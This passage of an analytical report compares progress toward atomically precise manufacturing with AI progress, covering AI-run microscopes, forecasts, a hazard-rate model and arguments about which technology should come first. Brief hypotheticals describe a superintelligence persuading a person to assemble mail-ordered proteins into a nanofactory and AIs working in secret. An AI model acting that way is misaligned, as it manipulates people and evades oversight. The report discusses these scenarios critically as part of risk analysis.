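Drexler expects design to limit progress on later generations of machinery too, and AI to determine how fast that progress is. If he is right, APM development could accelerate about as much as AI does. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler, who originated the idea of APM, nevertheless advises readers to set the subject aside for now, because AI-driven advances in robotics, production and research would have broadly similar effects. He writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary".

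AI can already propose candidate tool molecules for the hard path, but knowing which ones would work is harder. To predict whether a bond will form or break, chemists have to solve the quantum equations for the electrons, which they can do exactly only for very small systems. The usual approximations can still occupy a supercomputing cluster for days or weeks.

AI programs trained on the results of such calculations can reproduce them much faster, but when the calculations are approximate, the programs reproduce their errors too. AI agents can also set up the calculations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) announces a group of agents that runs a complex simulation method from start to finish.

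Reaction rates depend exponentially on energy barriers, so small errors in calculating those barriers matter. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and errors of that size are common. CBN's placement of carbon on silicon depended on two bonds whose calculated strengths differed by only 0.06 electronvolts.

Designers can avoid some of this by choosing reactions with wide margins. In the simplest model, where only heat determines whether the right outcome or a wrong one occurs, an energy gap of about 0.5 electronvolts keeps the chance of the wrong one below one in 10⁸ at room temperature. A designer who trusts the simulation only to within 0.1 electronvolts can require a calculated gap of 0.6. CBN's chemists did something similar when they redesigned their tool to remove silicon. AI could search far more molecules for wide margins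 than chemists can, but it can't protect against a problem that nobody thought to simulate.

### AI at the microscope

On the hard path, experimenters spend much of their time on the microscope's tip, which changes shape whenever it touches something. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) review two decades of work by Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham and ask whether AI control of the tip, with error correction, could bring Drexler's nanofactory closer. They don't predict that it will, and they say anything like APM would need automated decisions at every stage, from recognising what is in an image to choosing the next move.

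Their own experiments with copper show how awkward the tip can be to use. They load it by pushing it into a copper surface, then try to set down one atom at a time. They rarely place several single atoms in a row because a clump usually follows, though other groups have made hundreds of more consistent transfers. To add an atom to one already on the surface, they lowered the tip slightly off centre, because lowering it directly onto the atom only pushed the atom aside.

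Automatic assembly is older than the current wave of AI. In 2014, a program at the US standards institute NIST automatically assembled structures with an STM, and two years later a Dutch group used thousands of automated moves to make a small atomic memory. Newer systems learn how to make each move from the results of earlier moves.

The Oak Ridge system that made news in September 2026 is one of these. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system slides carbon monoxide molecules across copper in a vacuum at 9.7 kelvin. One program finds the molecules in an image, and another assigns each target to a molecule. A third program chooses the voltage, current and speed for the push. It learned by reinforcement, receiving a score after each attempt, with a large bonus when the molecule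 landed close enough to its target.

The system arranged 37 molecules into a lattice that made the copper's surface electrons behave like those in graphene. AZoNano reports about 900 attempts over 25 hours, or roughly 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule. Neither account gives a success rate for single moves.

Narasimha and colleagues report that a person had to repair the tip when the moves started to fail. AZoNano's article is therefore more accurate where it calls the process semi-automated than in its opening, which says that the system worked for more than 25 hours without a human operator.

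The task was also much easier than mechanosynthesis. In a smaller test, a molecule counted as placed if it came within 0.3 nanometres of its target, about twice the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond. The system only slid molecules sideways and didn't join them to one another or build upwards.

AI can now do some of the tip repair as well. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, connected general-purpose language models to an STM at Boston College. A human expert first taught the system the usual methods, such as tapping the tip on the surface or applying a voltage pulse. The researchers then deliberately damaged a tip, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repaired it in 71 minutes with no further help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 repaired a different tip in 116 minutes, despite a jammed motor that the researchers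 had told it about. A human expert checked both results. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed with the same instructions as Claude.

Repairing the tip is hard to script because the same action can have opposite effects. In the Claude run, the first of two consecutive, identical voltage pulses left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it.

In one failed run, the researchers bent another tip without telling the model. The model tried every method it had, suggested that the tip had a second point, and stopped without identifying the bend. It may not have had enough evidence, since a human who took over couldn't get a sharp image either. In another run, the model spent 222 minutes looking for a clean patch of sample and gave up. Someone then turned the sample holder by hand, and the model finished the job in 29 minutes. When the motor first jammed, before anyone had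 told the model about it, the model guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue.

More sensors and motors would prevent some of these failures, and models newer than those used in the July 2026 runs may do better. CBN's method also avoids much of the tip problem, because each fresh molecule serves as a new tip. An AI system could probably run far more trials of CBN's reactions than the company's researchers do now, but nobody appears to have reported such a system.

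Imaging could get faster too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* describes a joint experiment with MIT in which algorithms steered an electron beam through a crystal at room temperature. The algorithms locate the target atoms without taking a full image each time. The beam made more than 40,000 atomic defects in about 40 minutes, or roughly 17 per second, which is about a thousand times the pace of the carbon monoxide system. It can only push columns of atoms out of place inside an existing crystal, so it doesn't assemble anything, but the experiment shows that a minute per operation isn't a fundamental limit.

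### The "nanofabricator"

Seventeen days before the Oak Ridge news, the Danish company ATLANT 3D launched a machine called the Nanofabricator Pro. The two announcements are unrelated, though easy to confuse. ATLANT 3D's *Unique Direct Processing Platform Technology* explains that the company's process uses a very small nozzle to deliver reactive gases to a chosen area, where they react with the surface. The operator decides where the material goes, but the process does not position single molecules.

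In its launch announcement, ATLANT 3D (2026) calls the machine a platform for AI-driven materials discovery, but it gives no tasks or success rates and describes self-driving operation as its "next frontier". The machine may be useful for prototyping chips and sensors, but it is not a nanofactory or an early version of one.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Chemistry offers better evidence of what AI can do with a whole laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes a robotic laboratory in California where software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and the system tried again when a recipe failed. The paper reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists then examined the data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified some of the products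 and that none of them was new. The dispute over what the robots had made took months, much longer than the experiments.

AI systems now choose the research question too. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, GPT-5.4 and the company's own AI picked a research area, wrote and rated proposals, and ran the experiments in an automated laboratory. The work, announced in June 2026, improved a reaction that drug chemists use to attach nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. The reaction still takes 18 hours at 60°C, and a smarter AI doesn't make it finish sooner, though an automated laboratory can run many such reactions side by side.

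Laboratories like these could make tool molecules for the hard path and test new proteins for the soft path. Work on the instruments would be harder to speed up. AI can design a vacuum chamber and write its control software, but someone still has to machine, ship and assemble the parts. After opening an ultra-high-vacuum chamber, researchers typically bake it for a day or more to drive off water, then have to cool the microscope again. APM would also need equipment that nobody has built, such as large arrays of separately controlled tips, and the first versions will probably not work.

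### The claim that it would take a year or two

In one of the boldest predictions about speed, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks they would probably have something like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two into this process". *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the passage.

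Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, describes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) how a superintelligence could build a nanofactory. It designs proteins, emails their DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins assemble into a first, crude nanofactory, which builds better machinery. This route follows Drexler's soft path but skips almost all the trial and error.

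The computational physicist who called diamond mechanosynthesis fairly dead in 2023 thinks the research would still need trial and error, even with AI. He points out that a program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, while a laboratory has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong last time. He doesn't expect better theory to make experiments unnecessary, because simulations of real materials depend on approximations. His main example is the Nottingham attempt at diamond mechanosynthesis, which stopped because of poor images before anyone could try the theorists' tools.

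He also doubts that Yudkowsky's route avoids the problem. A protein machine might hold the tools, but it wouldn't stop two reactive tools from sticking together, and it would wobble more than a computer-controlled microscope.

The physicist's example is weaker now that Cowie and colleagues have placed carbon on silicon, but they succeeded by changing the surface and the microscope as well as the tool, which required a laboratory. He also wrote that no AI could work out that a careless colleague had been contaminating the samples. The Boston College team's bent tip was close to a test of this claim, and three years later the model still didn't find the cause.

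One reader replied that the physicist was answering the wrong question. The reader agreed that ordinary research might well take many decades, but argued that a million cooperating superintelligences could try far more ideas than humans ever have, and wouldn't have to use diamond. They could plan every step in advance for human technicians to carry out, and might have a specialised automated laboratory within a year or two. The reader gave them about a 50% chance of producing some kind of powerful nanofactory, but admitted that this was a wild guess.

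The physicist answered that computing power and laboratory space on Earth are limited, and that setting up enough of them could take more than a year before the real work began. If the AIs had to work in secret, they would be slower still.

### A rough estimate for APM

Both sides are guessing, because almost nobody has worked out how long a given AI workforce would need to develop a given technology. Epoch AI calls this the missing half of the debate. Its staff find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. They are less sure of the next step in Cotra's argument, which assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main limit on technological progress.

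They propose defining the technology concretely, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time or resources the AIs would need. They know of only one public example of this approach, Damon Binder's study of energy production after AGI, which found that a minimal solar power system built by plentiful robots could double in size within weeks.

Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can model a superintelligence, people can still assess the claim that one could build nanotechnology in a few years. They can ask whether a billion AIs that merely matched top human experts could do it. If so, smarter AIs could too, and if not, people would at least know which extra abilities the claim depends on.

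For APM, the definition could be Snodin's threshold for consequential APM. Suppose that a million AIs match human experts, think much faster and start with today's laboratories. The work might then divide like this:

| Step | What more thinking would shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Find reactions that build stiff solids | Choosing tools with wide margins | Making the molecules, cooling the microscope, repeating trials |
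| Reload the tools | Designing the chemistry | Testing for wear over many cycles |
| Run many tools at once | Chip layouts, control software | Making the chips, probably several times |
| Build a factory that copies itself | Planning and simulating the whole system | Finding faults in machinery too small to take apart |

How much AI could speed the research depends heavily on how the time divides between thinking and physical work. Suppose, for illustration, that APM needs 40 rounds of research, each building on the last, and that each round takes people nine months of thinking and three months of physical work. People would need 40 years. AIs that did all the thinking instantly would still need ten. To finish in two years, they would also have to cut the physical work to less than three weeks per round or reduce the number of rounds.

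AI systems could, to some extent, both learn more from each round of experiments and shorten the rounds. With enough laboratories, they could test a hundred designs in each round instead of one. Three weeks per round is already realistic for many experiments on the soft path, where a company can make DNA to order, but it looks much less realistic for a new kind of vacuum instrument.

Research speed is also limited by the number of trials needed to show that a reaction is reliable, which more thinking doesn't reduce. To show with 95% confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 10⁸ attempts, researchers need about 300 million attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, a single microscope would take about 570 years. A thousand microscopes would take seven months, as would one instrument as fast as the electron beam at Oak Ridge.

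On these assumptions, Cotra's year or two looks too short for consequential APM unless the AIs started with plentiful robots and laboratories or found a route with far fewer steps. A decade seems easier to defend, but this estimate is crude and depends heavily on the guessed number of rounds.

### What this does to the order

AI short of AGI makes APM more likely to come first, for any given date of AGI. In the same invented example, AI that halved the thinking time would cut the 40 years to 25. APM would still come first only if AGI were more than 25 years away.

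The same AI also brings AGI closer, probably by more. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so they don't have to wait for a chamber to bake or a molecule to arrive. Faster progress in AI could therefore shorten the time to APM and still make APM less likely to arrive before AGI.

To cut the timeline from 25 years to ten, AI would have to take over all the thinking: choosing the questions, designing the experiments and working out why they failed. An AI that could do this as well as human experts, in this field and others, would already be AGI. The main exception would be a program that did for stiff materials what AlphaFold did for proteins but could do little else. It would need to learn from far more experimental results than CBN's trials have produced.

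Cotra and the physicist therefore disagree mostly about what happens after AGI. Whether superhuman AIs would need two years or twenty to build a nanofactory matters a lot for the risk from AGI, but it hardly changes the risk that APM poses on its own.

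## Past predictions and current forecasts of which comes first

Forecasters have been giving dates for APM for forty years, and no one had built a nanofactory by any of the dates that have passed. AI, by contrast, has recently progressed faster than forecast.

### Four decades of dates

Drexler disliked giving dates. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what to expect by about 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual reply, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. Ten years later Creative Loafing, a weekly paper in North Carolina, reported this as a plain prediction for 2007.

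Drexler's other dates varied with the question and with who was interpreting him. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a 2022 blog post, reads *Engines of Creation* as predicting assemblers within 30 years, or by 2016. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it came out, took Drexler's estimate to be "under fifty years", a period that hasn't ended yet. According to a prediction archive at Elon University, Drexler wrote in 1993 that trends pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", with the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket, but a good phone in 2015 roughly matched one 1993 supercomputer.

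In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, he advised people counting on the benefits to plan on the technology taking 20 years, and people worried about a competitor developing it first to plan on ten. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but both dates, 2014 and 2004, have passed.

Other people's predictions were no better. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil picked 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to arrive. Mihail Roco, a senior adviser at the US National Science Foundation, said in 2006 that nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. In 2013 the historian James Burke imagined kits for building a "nano-fabricator" being sent worldwide in 2040. By 2018 Foresight's own writer was asking whether APM always appears to be about 20 years away.

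### The plan for a nanofactory by 2030

The Nanofactory Collaboration had the most detailed timetable. Freitas and Merkle started this loose network in 2000, and by 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. It planned to demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run many assembly lines in parallel. It hoped to finish these steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

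By 2023 it had not completed even the first stage. In 2007 the theorists finished a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, including the reactions needed to reload the tools, but the only experimental team gave up on diamond. The closest result to the first stage came in 2026, when Cowie and colleagues at CBN reported using mechanical force to place carbon on silicon. Freitas and Merkle are among that paper's 47 authors, so some of the same people eventually got a version of the first stage to work.

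The Nanofactory Collaboration had warned that its projections depended on money. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* puts the ideal budget at $1 million to $5 million a year for five years. The collaboration actually had donated time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or about $3.8 million in total.

Lack of money is a fair excuse for missing the dates, but the budget now looks far too small. Even the top of the range is $25 million over five years, and CBN's project, which is several times larger, has not got past the first stage.

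The network's full roadmap also took a long time to appear. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* (2006), a web page last updated in May 2025, lists a research proposal dated "2008/2025". The collaboration says the institute behind it published the proposal in 2025.

### Where the money went

Governments spent heavily in these years on kinds of nanotechnology other than atomically precise manufacturing. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $710 million for the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, and by 2015 its budget exceeded $1.5 billion. At that rate, the initiative spent as much in a day as the Nanofactory Collaboration's contributors gave in ten years.

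The nonprofits devoted to APM were tiny. Open Philanthropy found that the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which later published the roadmap, took in $2,194.

The first large investment in APM came from Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes passports and banknotes and wanted security features that forgers couldn't copy. Its sister company, CBN Nano Technologies, was incorporated in 2017 to work on APM. In July 2019 the Canadian government put C$40 million into the company's C$220 million project, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the other C$180 million was the bank-note company's own money.

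The government announced that the project would be the first to undertake atomically precise manufacturing "on a commercial scale", and promised 469 jobs. Seven years later, the largest carbon pattern CBN has reported contains 18 atoms. Ministers tend to make claims like these when announcing grants, which is a reason to discount the next such announcement too.

Snodin guessed in 2022 that well-directed funding for advanced nanotechnology was $10 million to $100 million a year worldwide. He thought most of it went to CBN and Zyvex, whose scanning-probe methods he did not consider the most promising.

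### Neglect or difficulty

Drexler blames the slow progress on neglect. He thinks nobody made a coordinated effort because researchers and funders never agreed that APM was feasible or on how to reach it. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* adds that scientists already disliked answering for fears about nanobots, and did not want the public to expect medical miracles that scientists had no idea how to produce.

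Richard Jones thinks progress toward atomically precise manufacturing has been slow mainly because the science is hard. He accepts that ambitious, uncertain projects have trouble getting grants, but argues that nanoscientists have done plenty of experiments that bear directly on the proposals in *Nanosystems*, even though nobody funded them as work on Drexler's program. If there were an easy route, someone working on surfaces or molecular motors would probably have stumbled on part of it.

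The two explanations overlap because difficulty is one cause of neglect. Snodin notes that the first few steps towards APM have little commercial value, so companies have no reason to take them and academics have little reason to care. National security might have supplied a motive. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* describes its author's former belief that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if Americans had had credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was researching it. He later changed his mind, partly after reading about the Manhattan Project and partly because of how the world responded to COVID.

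CBN's project is the closest thing to a test of Drexler's and Jones's views. In 2014 Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. CBN's C$220 million was worth somewhat more than that in 2019, and it went to one company pursuing one method. The money produced something that decades of interest without funding had not, which supports Drexler. But the company took about nine years from its founding to get carbon atoms to stay where the researchers put them, on a surface chosen for being easy to work with, which supports Jones.

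I don't expect either man to be fully right, but difficulty seems the better guide to the future. Neglect can explain why the first step came in 2026 instead of, say, 2010, but it doesn't make the many remaining steps easy. Because of that neglect, the historical pace would be a poor forecast if governments ever decided to spend billions.

### What people who studied the question have estimated

Of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 and 2015, Drexler and Phoenix thought that APM dangerous enough to matter might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone expected it to take longer. None of these forecasts is a probability estimate. The decade has passed without those conditions being met, so the shorter forecast hasn't been shown wrong, but it is little help in predicting what will happen.

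In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal Oxford survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology would wipe out humanity before 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI. The median for nanotechnology accidents was 0.5%. Anyone who answered 5% for the weapons must have thought them at least 5% likely to exist by 2100, and presumably far more likely. But the respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't ask them whether AI would come first.

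In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson gave a much longer timeline, guessing that something roughly equivalent to advanced nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away.

Snodin's 2022 estimates are the most useful, because he broke the question into parts. He has a relevant PhD and had spent the equivalent of about nine months of full-time work on the subject. His numbers are for advanced nanotechnology, not just APM:

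- a 20 to 70% chance that it is feasible at all
- if it is feasible, a median arrival date of 2110
- a 4 to 5% chance that it arrives by 2040
- a 1 to 2% chance that it arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first

He called these guesses very rough and unstable. A commenter found even the 1 to 2% estimate astonishingly high, and Snodin agreed that the world did not seem to be on track for advanced nanotechnology within 20 years.

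The median of 2110 already assumes faster progress. Snodin guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace, the other 90% would take 315 years, slightly beyond the far end of Hanson's range. To finish by 2110, the field would have to progress about three and a half times as fast.

Most of Snodin's 4 to 5% estimate comes from scenarios in which transformative AI leads to the technology. Snodin multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the technology is feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to it by 2040, which gives about 3%. The other 1 to 2% is the chance that the technology arrives without transformative AI.

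The 16% looks low now. If it were 60%, the same calculation would give a 12% chance of AI followed by nanotechnology. Advanced nanotechnology would then be more likely by 2040 than Snodin thought, but less likely to arrive before AI. A forecast that nanotechnology will come sooner could therefore be correct without being evidence of a danger separate from AI.

### What the forecasting sites measure

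Public forecasting sites give higher probabilities, mostly because their questions cover easier milestones. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* showed a 24% chance by 2030, 56% by 2040 and 77% by 2050, based on forecasts from only 19 people. A technology can also be proven feasible decades before anyone builds it, and the question didn't exclude proofs found by AGI.

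In November 2025, Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* put the probability at 14%. Manifold is a play-money prediction market, and hardly anyone had traded on this question. The question was about core APM, a level that ribosomes already meet, so a generous judge might accept a modest laboratory device.

A companion question, Manifold's *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, comes much closer to describing the dangerous version of the technology. It uses Snodin's thresholds for cost and speed and requires at least 99.9% of a product's atomic structure to match the design. That is lenient by the standards of *Nanosystems*, since one misplaced atom in a thousand would mean about 5 × 10²² errors in a kilogram of carbon. A factory with that error rate might still make dangerous goods, but it would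 struggle to make working copies of its own finest parts.

### When AGI might come

Expert forecasts for AGI still differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expects it in 2047.

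Those dates are probably late for AGI as defined here, because beating the top tenth of professionals in every such occupation is harder than matching experts at nearly all cognitive work. The panel also answered in April and May, before the strongest models of 2026 came out. But the dates leave out futures in which it doesn't happen this century, which makes them look earlier.

People inside the AI companies expect much faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. An AI could make such a discovery without being AGI, and people who work at an AI company may be prone to believe in its product, but they also see new models before the public does.

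Recent experience favours the faster forecasts of AI progress, whereas forecasts of APM have never proved too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) is by a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI can do. When she made her forecasts, the best model measured had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

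### The race in numbers

A simple model can combine these forecasts. Suppose that each technology has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance per year of arriving, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Call the rates hN for APM and hA for AGI. Then:

P(APM first) = hN / (hN + hA)

The formula works because each technology has some chance of arriving in any year before either has arrived. If AGI's chance is always 99 times APM's, APM has a 1% chance of arriving first.

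The estimate of hN uses the middle of Snodin's range, 1.5% over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, or about 0.084% a year. His 1.5% leaves out futures in which AI arrives first, but correcting for that would raise the rate only to about 0.09%. For AGI, hA is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median number of years until it arrives.

The table uses a median of four years for the optimists at AI companies and 24 years for the expert panel. The ten-year median is just a point between the two.

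| Median for AGI | AGI's hazard rate | APM first, at Snodin's rate | APM first, at ten times his rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (2030) | 17.3% a year | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 years (2036) | 6.9% a year | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| 24 years (2050) | 2.9% a year | 2.8% | 22.5% |

If the three AGI dates are equally likely, Snodin's rate implies about a 1.5% chance that APM comes first. Nearly two thirds of that chance comes from the 2050 case, so APM comes first mostly in scenarios where AI progress stalls.

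The right-hand column uses ten times Snodin's rate because his number could easily be wrong by a lot. At that higher rate, there is about a 14% chance of advanced nanotechnology within 18 years without help from AGI. I know of no specialist who has argued for a number that high without conditions about funding.

### Why a constant rate is wrong

Too many steps are still missing for anyone to build a nanofactory in 2027. A constant rate gives 2027 the same chance as 2039, so it overstates the chance in the early years, which matter most if AGI is close.

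Suppose instead that APM can't arrive before 2036 and then has the same arrival rate of 0.084% a year. APM can then arrive first only if AGI takes more than ten years. The three results fall to about 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.1%.

But if Snodin's 1.5% by 2040 is right and none of it falls before 2036, all of it must fall in the last four years, at about 0.38% a year. If that higher rate continued, the chances of APM arriving first would be 0.4%, 2.6% and 8.7%. Moving the probability later makes APM less likely to arrive first if AGI is near and more likely to if AGI is far off, so I trust the first row of the table more than the last. With AGI four years away, every version that starts from Snodin's estimate gives 0.5% or less.

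The formula also treats the two technologies as independent, but AI progress raises both rates. If both double, the odds don't change, and whichever technology comes first arrives sooner. If hA rises by a larger factor than hN, which seems likely, APM becomes less likely to come first.

Ignoring this link can greatly overstate the chance that APM comes first. Suppose two futures are equally likely, with invented rates for APM. In one, AI advances quickly, the median time to AGI is four years, and hN is 0.2% a year. In the other, AI advances slowly, the median is 24 years, and hN is 0.04% a year. The chance that APM comes first, averaged over the two futures, is about 1.3%. Using the average hN of 0.12% in both futures would give 2.3%, because that average includes a boost from fast AI that the slow future lacks.

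### How far the laboratory results should move the estimate

Snodin made his estimate before CBN published its main results. He wrote that moving atoms with scanning probes didn't seem to have improved much since 1989, and that surprisingly quick progress with this method was perhaps the most likely way for APM to turn out much easier than it looked. Barrera and colleagues published CBN's hydrogen results in December 2025, and the carbon results followed five months later, so his hN should go up.

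By Snodin's estimate, about 15 of 1,000 possible futures, as they looked in 2022, contain advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without AI coming first. Suppose that CBN places carbon by 2026 in 300 of the 1,000. That number is a guess, but Snodin knew that the project existed and had money. CBN has now placed carbon, so we are in one of those 300 futures. Even if they include all 15 of the nanotechnology futures, the chance rises only from 1.5% to 5%, which is a factor of 3.3 rather than ten.

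The real factor should be smaller, because some of those 15 futures reach nanotechnology through proteins and DNA, whether or not CBN succeeds. If ten of the 15 are among the 300, the chance is 3.3%, and hN has roughly doubled. Someone who gave CBN only a 10% chance in 2022 would have to update more, but a person that sceptical about the first step would probably also have started with a much lower hN.

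The experiments make APM more likely to be feasible, but raising Snodin's middle estimate of feasibility from 45% to 100% would only slightly more than double the forecast, and results involving 18 carbon atoms don't justify certainty. Any larger increase would have to come from expecting faster progress. The burst of papers in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of faster progress, since a company that files patents may hold back results for years and then publish them together.

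Doubling hN gives about a 1.0% chance that APM comes first if the median for AGI is four years away, 2.4% if it is ten, and 5.5% if it is 24. These estimates still rest on what one man called his own wild guess, so I wouldn't rely on the decimal places.

A large increase in funding could change these forecasts more than the demonstration of another reaction would. The Nanofactory Collaboration always expected that a first demonstration of diamond mechanosynthesis would bring in large corporate and government funding. CBN's demonstration used silicon and has attracted little outside comment so far. A national programme with a budget in the billions would be a good reason to raise hN again, especially if AGI still looked decades away.

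## How much weight nanotechnology deserves in arguments for faster AI

Some of the people who worried most about advanced AI also wanted it early, partly because of nanotechnology. They usually meant superintelligence, or AI that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Their argument was about which technology should come first, and it supports building AI faster only if several other things are also true.

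### The argument from order of arrival

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argued that people should take on AI first because developing safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than developing safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called that beside the point.

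Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller statement of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. If superintelligence comes first, it could help prevent wars and terrorist attacks that use advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. He thought the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

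Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk, and that a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the total risk is 14.5%.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the question in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He could not see how nanotechnology would make safe AI easier to build, so he greatly preferred that safe AI come before nanotechnology, all else being equal. He also doubted the nanotechnologists' usual plan of building defences before weapons, because defence tends to need more sophisticated technology than attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

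Bostrom kept the same preferred order in *Superintelligence* (2014), but by then he was much less keen on speed. The book distinguishes between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid strike, build up the longer the world stays vulnerable. Step risks come from making a transition, such as creating superintelligence. Moving faster reduces exposure to state risks but leaves less time to prepare for the transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

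In the invented numbers, "all else being equal" means that AI carries a 10% risk whenever it arrives. Changing that assumption can reverse the result. Suppose nanotechnology comes first, AI arrives thirty years later than it otherwise would, and the extra safety research cuts AI's risk to 4%. The total risk is then 8.8%, lower than the 10% from having AI first.

To get from a preferred order to a reason for hurrying, someone has to believe four things:

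- APM has a serious chance of arriving before AGI unless people speed AGI up.
- APM would then be likely to cause a catastrophe.
- AGI would guard against that catastrophe.
- Hurrying adds less risk from AI than it removes from APM.

### Whether hurrying changes which comes first

APM's slow progress is the main evidence against a close race between APM and AGI. Doubling Snodin's rate to allow for CBN's results still gives APM only about a 2.4% chance of arriving before AGI, if the median date for AGI is ten years away. Speeding up AI can help only in that small share of cases.

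Faster AI may not help much even there, because it also speeds up APM. Suppose a big push doubles AGI's yearly chance of arriving, so that the median falls from ten years to five. If the better AI also doubles APM's yearly chance, the chance that APM comes first stays at 2.4%. Both technologies would arrive sooner, and safety researchers would lose five years.

The push would probably speed up AGI more than APM. If APM's rate rises by only half, its chance of coming first falls to 1.8%. If APM then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the push would remove about 0.06 percentage points of risk. It would do more harm than good if losing five years of safety research raised the risk from AI by more than that.

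### Whether AGI would guard against APM

The 10% figure is a placeholder. The scenario studies describe how nano-built weapons could lead to a catastrophe, but they don't support any particular probability.

Bostrom argues in his 2014 book that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people and would be better at recognising when a new technology needs precautions. That is a good answer to the risk of accidents, such as an unplanned release of grey goo. But specialists came to fear weapons more than accidents, and a superintelligence couldn't prevent those just by being careful. Someone would have to give it the power to find and stop every group building them, which could mean surveillance on a scale that few people would accept.

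Yudkowsky described a gentler mechanism in 2001. An AI with good values working on nanotechnology would develop defences but refuse to design weapons, so defences would progress faster than weapons. This works only if nearly all capable AI systems behave that way, because a government that wanted weapons would look for a system willing to design them.

AGI, as this report defines it, also requires much less capability than superintelligence. AI that matches human experts could speed up work on nanofactories well before any AI could police them.

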